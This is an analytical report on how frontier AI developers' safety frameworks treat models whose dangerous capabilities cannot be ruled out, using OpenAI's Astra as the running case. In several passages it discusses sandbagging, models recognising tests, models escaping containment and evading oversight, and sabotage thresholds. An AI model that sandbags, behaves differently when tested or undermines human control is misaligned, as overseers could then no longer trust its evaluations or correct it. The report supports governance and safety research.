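# How AI safety frameworks act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

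## Capability thresholds and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its tests had not yet shown whether Astra could break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI nonetheless tightened its security and paused some of its own work on the model, under rules it first published in December 2023.

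A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test its models for severe risks and what it must do at each level of capability. Most of the harm that AI can do falls outside these frameworks, and companies deal with it under other policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the frameworks suit dangers that are severe and credible, that are fast or hard to reverse, and that are greater than those existing tools already pose. Each member covers at least two of these areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, including the automation of AI research.

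### From a proposal to common practice

The idea dates from 2023. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states how much capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

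METR hoped that both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the worry premature could accept this, since development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they did not. But the evaluations had to be "sufficiently accurate", an important condition because the compromise depends on tests giving an answer. METR left some room for doubt by asking developers to name the observations that would indicate that it "is (or strongly might be) unsafe to continue scaling", but it did not specify a probability for "strongly might be".

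Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had brought the first such policy into force a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals with the underlying design. The policy was modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a description of dangerous abilities with the measures required for a model at that level. Anthropic conceded that the analogy is imperfect because the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the upper ASLs concern systems that nobody had built. It also compared the situation to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly develop a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost. A manufacturer would then need a way to look for new powers and a plan for what to do if it found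 one.

OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In a 2023 paper, the UK government likewise recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each, and be ready to pause if the measures were not in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured similar commitments from more companies. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies would publish frameworks and say when a severe risk would count as "intolerable". In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that point.

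Four more companies joined later. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Why the thresholds measure ability

The Seoul promise is about risk, but nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared set their limits by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives reasons for preferring capability thresholds to the main alternatives.

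One alternative is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But better algorithms now let developers build risky systems with less compute, and a model trained with a lot of compute may have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore regards compute as a first filter at best.

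The other alternative is to limit risk itself, stated as the probability and size of a harm. This comes closest to what the public cares about. Aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of failures that engineers understand. AI developers have no comparable record, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in ways that nobody has yet seen. The OECD reports that when participants at the AI Action Summit raised these difficulties, others replied that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

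Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A developer can test whether a model gives clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen without estimating how many people would want them. But the test leaves out much that affects the risk, including who will have access to the model and how well prepared their targets are. More importantly here, tests may not settle whether a model has a capability. A developer can look up in its own records how much compute it used, but it has to infer capability from how the model behaves.

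### One model through the ordinary process

The question was settled for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra. Before there is a model to test, OpenAI draws up a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm in a given field, and derives two thresholds from it. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

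Testers next run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do. They try to draw out its full ability with tools, prompting or further training, because a model that does badly under poor conditions may do well under better ones. This is called elicitation. OpenAI then compares the results with the thresholds. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and below Critical.

That finding determines what OpenAI must do. METR quotes the framework as requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model, and suitable security controls while OpenAI develops one. A Critical model would also need safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

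Developers decide last whether to release a model, and they judge this separately, by the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the threshold at which a capability becomes worrying from the threshold at which this remaining risk becomes acceptable. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer has to improve them, restrict the release or withhold the model.

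### Crossed, not crossed, undecided

After evaluating a model against a capability threshold, a developer may conclude that the model has crossed it, conclude that it has not, or be unable to tell. GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed High but not Critical. In early August, OpenAI could not yet tell whether Astra had crossed Critical. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had.

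"Undecided" describes the evidence about a model. Testing Astra further after 7 August changed what OpenAI knew about its abilities, not the abilities themselves. But a case can also be undecided because the threshold is vaguely worded, and more testing may not resolve that. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and two people who agree about everything a model has done could still disagree about whether the number of systems counts as "many".

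A finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic reported in its 2023 policy that earlier evaluations had put a model similar to Claude 2 "strictly below" ASL-3, but acknowledged on the same page that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what such models can do. Both statements can be true only if ruling out a capability requires less than proving its absence. In practice, it means showing that the model is below the threshold, with evidence that meets the framework's standards. This was fairly easy to support for Claude 2. The model sometimes produced information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but Anthropic judged that it did so too unreliably to add significantly to the danger.

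Anthropic also left itself a margin. It designed its tests to trigger early, at roughly a sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the level of real concern. (Effective compute is a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods.) It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly missed the trigger in one round would still be short of the sixfold growth that would make it dangerous when the next round came. As a result, a triggered test shows only that the model may be close to that level, and a framework built to give early warning will produce undecided findings even when it works as intended.

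### Who has to prove what

"We have not shown that the model is dangerous" and "we have shown that the model is not dangerous" are easy to confuse, because both are true when thorough testing finds no dangerous capability. When the evidence is thin, the first can be true while the second is false.

Suppose a developer gives a model twenty attempts at breaking into a hardened system, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of failing all twenty. The developer has therefore not shown that the model is dangerous, but has also shown little about its safety, since a real attacker can try more than twenty times. If the model failed a hundred times in a row, the developer could fairly claim to have excluded a one-in-ten success rate, because a model with that rate would have only about a three in 100,000 chance of failing every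 attempt. This assumes that the attempts were independent and that the testers had elicited the model's best performance.

What the developer should do after the twenty failures depends on where its framework places the burden of proof.

| Finding | If the developer must act only once danger is shown | If the developer must act unless safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Strengthen safeguards or halt | Strengthen safeguards or halt |
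| Not crossed | Continue | Continue |
| Undecided | Continue | Strengthen safeguards or pause |

The two rules differ only in the bottom row, but they give developers different reasons to test. A company that tests little will find little, which leaves it free to proceed if someone has to show danger first, but counts against it if it has to show safety. The drawback of requiring companies to show safety is false alarms. METR warned in 2023 that researchers might not be able to build measures that reliably catch early signs of danger without being triggered constantly. And if no test can bound a model's abilities, a developer that had to *prove* safety could never proceed, so a workable version of the rule has to accept a lesser standard of evidence.

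Actual frameworks can also shift the burden of proof as evidence comes in. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training could continue until the model triggered a test. If the protections for the next level were ready, the company only had to make sure they were active before continuing. If they were not ready, it had to pause and determine whether the test had been too cautious or the model really was near the next level. It could resume without the new protections only after confirming that the model neither posed the higher level's risks nor came close to posing them. The same undecided result could therefore pause training at a developer that had not prepared the protections but not at one that had. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

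### Adding safeguards, pausing some work, halting development

An interim measure is one that a developer adopts while it is still unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The mildest is to add safeguards and proceed as planned. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. If the safeguards later prove unnecessary, the company will have spent money and perhaps annoyed some users with needless refusals, but its product will have stayed available.

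A company can go further and pause only some of its work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, while other work on the model continued. Such a pause addresses a danger that withholding a release does not. Anthropic separates deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one, since it might be stolen or escape during internal use. A company that withholds a model but runs it on poorly isolated machines has addressed only the deployment risks.

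Halting development means the developer stops making the model more capable until its protections are adequate. METR envisaged that the halt might have to be indefinite for the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in 2025, eight contained conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment; six had both. Because a company still has the existing model after a halt, Anthropic's first policy also covered a model that turned out to have passed the next level during training. The company would immediately lock down access to the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and its leaders would meet to decide whether to delete them.

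## What the companies' written rules require when evidence is undecided

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), under which the company announced its doubt about Astra, has no "cannot rule out" category. It lists three things that reviewers can do with a model's test results: determine that the model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for more research. Other clauses deal with models that look dangerous before anyone has made a finding, but they are spread across the document and describe the required level of suspicion in different words.

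The other large developers' texts also treat doubt piecemeal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets early-warning levels below its main thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version) counts some risks as Critical because Meta cannot measure them. Anthropic had a general rule for undecided cases until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law and describes what it has done in the past when the evidence about a model was undecided.

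| Framework | What triggers action | What the developer must or may do | When this binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a threshold | Must apply the higher safeguards | Development and release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Sabotage by a model is "plausible", or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Must explain the risk in published reports; may pause | Reports cover released models and some internal ones |
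| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model "appears likely to cross" a threshold | Must start work on safeguards | No deadline while the finding is open |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Must add safeguards and security controls | Development and release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level | Must "halt further development" | Development |
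| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI is "unable to rule out" that a model has reached a threshold | Has treated such models as having crossed it | A past practice, with no promise to repeat it |
| Google | A model reaches an alert threshold | Must assess how close it is and form a response plan | Mainly before outside release; security of the weights also during development |
| Google | Google "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control | Must reassess the risk periodically and add safeguards if it is unacceptable | Outside release and high-risk internal use |
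| Meta | A model brings new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot bound | Must finish its assessments and validate safeguards before continuing | Development and release |

Of these rules, only Anthropic's old one required protective action whenever the evidence was undecided. Meta requires it for a narrow class of risks, and OpenAI requires it for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Otherwise, OpenAI and Google ask for preparation or further study once there are warning signs, and neither says what to do when a model's assessment is inconclusive. Anthropic's current policy permits a pause in that situation but does not require one.

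### Where an undecided model fits

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then reads a report on the results. If no test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include probing by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. These responses are only examples, so the group was free to respond to Astra in some other way. OpenAI does not specify whether it should hold back a release, add safeguards or carry on while the group waits for more evidence.

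Google's framework has rules for when an assessment indicates that a model has reached one of Google's levels and for when it indicates that the model has reached none. In the second case, Google considers the risk acceptable for further development and deployment because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. The framework has no rule for an assessment that indicates neither. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, so its staff probably use judgement to decide unclear cases and then apply the matching rule.

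Meta's scheme places a model in the lowest tier, "moderate or lower", if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta has described, and in the High tier if its deployment could. The tier for a model with inconclusive test results depends on what "could" means. It may mean that the model really has the ability, which an inconclusive test fails to establish. Or it may mean that, for all anyone knows, the model has the ability, in which case a model with inconclusive results already counts as High.

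The second sense fits better with Meta's testing instructions. Meta wants its assessments to find an upper bound on the risk before any safeguards, using a model equipped with the tools and supporting software that would be available in the planned deployment. An upper bound has to allow for any ability that testers have not ruled out. But Meta never explicitly says that an inconclusive result puts a model in the High tier, and a company that preferred the first sense could find support for it in the same table of thresholds.

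Version 2 of Anthropic's policy avoided the difficulty by requiring Anthropic to prove only one thing, that a model was below a threshold. If it could not, the model received the higher safeguards. The rule also affected development, because Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The same policy allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Establishing which standard a model needs takes time. Without this permission, a company might have to either delay a release until its testers had finished or release the model under safeguards that might prove too weak.

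How strict such a rule is depends on what a company must show to satisfy it, and Anthropic's own reports indicate that this was hard to show. When Anthropic introduced version 2 of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one. In one area of risk, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the old policy called for. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little danger at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

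By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. For a model above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was close to what the threshold would have required, although Anthropic maintained that the model was below it. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the whole scheme.

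### What an early warning obliges a developer to do

Google assesses its models at intervals, so a model might pass a critical capability level between assessments. To try to prevent this, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, using test results, expert opinion and other information. A model that reaches the threshold may be close to the critical level. Google then has to assess how close it is and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed, and use the results to form a response plan.

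Google says most response plans will centre on safeguards, but they do not have to. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This can be reasonable if a test turns out to be easier than its designers expected, or if every new model triggers the alert and it is no longer informative. Google can also make the system more sensitive by testing more often or adjusting the alert thresholds when progress reduces its safety margin. An alert requires Google only to investigate and plan, and whether anyone adds a safeguard depends on what the investigation concludes.

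The alert is also limited because Google's glossary describes a response plan as preparation for *future* models that may reach a critical level. It therefore deals mainly with doubt about timing, when everyone agrees that the present model is below the level but doesn't know how long that will last. OpenAI had a different problem with Astra, which might already have crossed the threshold. Google could use a response plan in such a case, since it has to assess the model's proximity to the critical level anyway, but its text does not specify what to do if that assessment fails.

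OpenAI's counterpart to the alert threshold, at the start of its rules on safeguards, is a commitment to begin work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding. It sets no deadline for finishing that work. The framework forbids OpenAI to deploy a model that has reached High before the safeguards are good enough, but it has no such rule for a model that only appears likely to reach High.

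"Likely" also implies a higher probability than "cannot rule out". Suppose the reviewers think there is one chance in five that a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. They cannot rule it out, but few people would call it likely. OpenAI's framework would certainly require testing, because it covers any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It probably would not require OpenAI to start on safeguards. The reviewers could choose whether to order a deep dive, because the framework leaves this to their discretion when automated tests indicate that a model "may possess or may be nearing" Critical capability. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a one-in-five estimate would hardly have counted as showing that the model was below the threshold, so the model would have received the higher safeguards.

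OpenAI thus requires more evidence for more burdensome actions. It must test a model if a dangerous capability is plausible, begin work on safeguards if the capability appears likely, and put them in place once it finds the capability or, for the Critical level, forecasts it. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasted effort, but it works badly if tests stay inconclusive for a long time, because the company can keep testing or preparing safeguards without putting them in place while the model gets stronger.

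The forecast clause is the most demanding of these. It requires any model "forecasted to reach" the Critical level to have the protections that a Critical model needs during development. The framework does not specify who makes the forecast, how far ahead it should look or how confident it should be. The clause covers many models with undecided evidence if a modest probability of reaching Critical in the next few months counts as a forecast. If only a firm prediction counts, the clause might not cover a model in Astra's position on 7 August, although OpenAI chose to tighten its security anyway.

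OpenAI comes closer to a general principle in its remarks on testing. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. It says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't explain how. It is more definite about the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in tests than it would in real use. OpenAI's potential response is to find a method of elicitation that overcomes sandbagging, or to replace the measured result with a "conservative upper bound" on the model's honest performance. If OpenAI used such an upper bound in every evaluation, a model with undecided results would usually count as having crossed the threshold. But OpenAI suggests it only for sandbagging, in a list of areas it is still researching.

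OpenAI's governance framework contains the plainest statement about what to do when the evidence about a model is undecided. OpenAI writes that it adds safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For example, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's version 2 made the same approach compulsory, but OpenAI describes it as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution" and does not promise to do it again. A critic could cite the passage as evidence of how OpenAI normally acts, but would have trouble proving a breach if the company acted differently.

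The governance framework also helps explain why undecided findings are so common. According to OpenAI, some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it. An exam on laboratory procedure might work this way. A model that fails is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that passes may also be unable to. Once models routinely pass such a test, the developer can no longer use it as evidence of safety, and the passing results are only weak evidence of danger.

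### Thresholds that doubt can satisfy

The rules discussed so far define a threshold separately from the evidence about whether a model has reached it. A company can also define the threshold so that a model reaches it if the company cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

Google includes uncertainty in its definition of a threshold for the danger that a model might escape its developers' control. The threshold is one of Google's "tracked capability levels", which sit below its critical levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches it when it can understand its own situation, and evade basic oversight, well enough that without further safeguards "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under this definition, failing to rule out the danger settles whether the model has reached the threshold, whereas for most thresholds it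 leaves the question open. Reviewers still have to judge what would count as ruling it out.

The consequences are fairly mild. Google must reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model for sensitive work. If that risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google may be able to use such a sensitive trigger because it has to do so little when the evidence is weak.

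Anthropic's current policy uses the word "plausible" similarly. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Such a system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic thinks a developer's argument for safety can be simple while the risk is "merely plausible", and can rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of other support, including restrictions on the model's access, monitoring of its behaviour and evidence that it does not tend to deceive. The developer never has to decide whether the model is simply dangerous or safe.

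A second threshold covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computation normally increase effective scale ninefold each year, so doubling the rate would mean an increase of about 81-fold, or two years of progress in one. The threshold can therefore be crossed before the acceleration happens and without proof that AI caused it.

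Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no such wording. This matters less for known kinds of weapons, because the company already has its ASL-3 protections running and plans to maintain or improve them in any case. It therefore does not need to settle whether a particular model requires them.

These broad triggers carry only a weak duty. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The call for a strong argument that a model is safe is among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than it has publicly analysed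 before, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. Version 2 required Anthropic to protect the model when in doubt, whereas version 3.4 mostly requires it to explain itself, though outsiders can at least check whether the explanation holds up.

Under Meta's rules, doubt has much heavier consequences but affects fewer models. Meta's definition of Critical includes a model that brings "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". This would cover a model with a dangerous new ability that nobody knows how to measure. It fits an inconclusive result on a familiar danger, such as hacking, less well, because the risk is already known and testers are only unsure whether one model poses it. The clause is also part of a broader condition, that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and that Meta could not reduce the risk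 in the planned deployment. A cautious reader could stretch the definition to cover Astra, but the text does not require that reading.

### Whether the duty reaches development

METR describes the halting conditions in safety frameworks as commitments to stop if worrying capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. Under that description, someone has to recognise the capability before the commitment takes effect. The four companies differ over what happens to development before then.

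OpenAI has the most direct clause. In each of its three areas of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), the entry for Critical capability requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The appendix gives examples of safeguards for High capability but none for Critical. Under the framework as written in April 2025, OpenAI would have to stop developing its first Critical model unless it had specified those safeguards and controls by then.

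It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that only might be Critical. OpenAI attaches the halt to the capability threshold. For models that it forecasts will reach Critical, it requires "additional safeguards" and does not mention halting. The natural reading is that OpenAI may continue to develop an undecided model as long as it strengthens the protections, which it could do without having defined a full Critical standard. A stricter reading is possible if the additional safeguards must be fit for Critical. OpenAI has never specified what such safeguards are, so it could not know that it had met the requirement and should stop until it did.

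Even for a model that is plainly Critical, the clause does not make clear what ends the halt or what "further development" includes. OpenAI could read "specified" to mean that it can resume as soon as it has written the standard down, though another part of the framework in effect requires more, because a Critical model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The clause presumably allows some work, since nobody could test a Critical model's safeguards without running it, but OpenAI does not say whether it also allows training the model for safety or using it to write code. OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and whether that met the clause depends partly on what "further development" covers.

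The halt might also come late for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model Critical in this area if it meets either of two conditions. The first is being a superhuman research agent, which tests might reveal early. The second is producing a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A company that relied on the second condition would already have had months of very fast progress by the time its own rule required it to stop.

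Meta also makes development of a Critical model conditional, because protecting one means restricting access to its weights so strictly that a normal development team could not work on it. Meta continues only if it has completed its risk assessments and has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The requirement to complete the assessments matters especially when evidence is undecided, since a developer cannot meet it by adding protections and leaving the question open. However, the framework's summary of the thresholds states the condition more loosely. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and calls for protection of the weights only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

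Google places far fewer conditions on development. Even when a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before releasing it outside the company. For the automation of AI research, it extends this requirement to high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure, but not to further development. Only the security of the weights affects whether work can continue, and Google may accept less security than it recommends if, for example, competitors protect similar models no better. A model that might have reached a critical level can hardly face stricter rules than one that has. So if Google had a model like Astra, its framework would let it keep training the model while the doubt lasted, provided it judged the weights secure enough.

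Google's framework has one clause that handles doubt sensibly. Google may give a model to a small group of trusted testers without a full capability assessment, provided the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Reviewers assume the model is dangerous and ask whether this particular use would still be safe. The method suits small, controlled releases but offers little help with a general release, where assuming the model is dangerous would usually lead to the same safeguards as finding that it is.

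Anthropic's position has changed most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's first policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3 dropped the general commitment, largely because Anthropic feared the effect of pausing while competitors continued. After readers found the new text unclear, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The July version goes slightly further, saying the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

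The policy still contains one firm commitment to delay, which applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The company must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If Anthropic is unsure how far its competitors have got, the commitment does not bind, so doubt has the opposite effect from the one it had in version 2. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

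### OpenAI's unfinished rules for Critical models

OpenAI knew in April 2025 that its Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical capabilities were incomplete. It stated that it had no model with such capabilities and expected to update the framework before it had one. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The gap remained when OpenAI published its governance framework and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

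In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and promised to revise it. The revision had not arrived two weeks later, when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, and the announcement still linked to version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. No revised version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, and version 2 seems to have still been in force in early December.

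OpenAI has also described new practices outside the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves from staff use to release.

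A requirement of this kind would treat an undecided model differently from the April 2025 rules. It applies because of the stage a model has reached or the kind of training OpenAI wants to do, so tests do not first have to show that the model is High or Critical. On 6 August, the day before OpenAI announced that it could not rule anything out, it would already have needed a safety case for a large training run on Astra.

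## Why tests can fail to rule a capability out

Most rules in the companies' frameworks depend on test results, although OpenAI can demand a safety case before a training run without waiting for them. Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they draw out too little of the model's ability, and they can find one that isn't there if the model has already seen the answers or the test is much easier than the real task. Either problem can stop a developer from ruling a capability out, because the developer needs both a low score and a reason to trust it.

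### Tests stand in for the real thing

Developers can seldom test directly for the capability a threshold describes. Google DeepMind points out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that nobody can directly observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers have to use a proxy, such as whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. The result is informative only to the extent that passing the exam correlates with the dangerous ability.

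A high score on a written test may not mean that a model can help someone do the work in a lab. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would help beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real lab, and set them tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

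Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so it leaves open whether models give novices "meaningful" assistance, as OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires.

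The trial was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The results were published the following February, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Studies with people take time even without a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written and multiple-choice biology tasks over two months. Hacking tests run entirely on computers, which helps explain how OpenAI could settle its doubt about Astra in 25 days. A similar doubt about biology might last until the company had replaced the model.

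### A failure may be the tester's

A model may fail a task it can do because the testers used it badly. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, although its testers try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, as an attacker could. But attackers will have access to scaffolds built after the tests.

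A better scaffold can raise a model's score considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of the company's standard one on an automated test of AI research skill. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The model scored 57.5 per cent with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7 per cent with OpenAI's own. Since the gain varies so much from test to test, a developer can't turn a lower bound into an upper bound by adding a standard allowance for better scaffolds.

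Trials with people have a similar weakness, because the results depend on how well the participants can draw out what a model is able to do. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. They had received four hours of general training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A more practised user might have got more help from the same models.

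### Models that recognise a test

Better scaffolds help only if the model is trying to do well on the test. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each, and recent models are fairly good at telling them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could distinguish them. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The highest score, from Claude Opus 4.6, means that given one record of each kind, it would pick out the test about 89 per cent of the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

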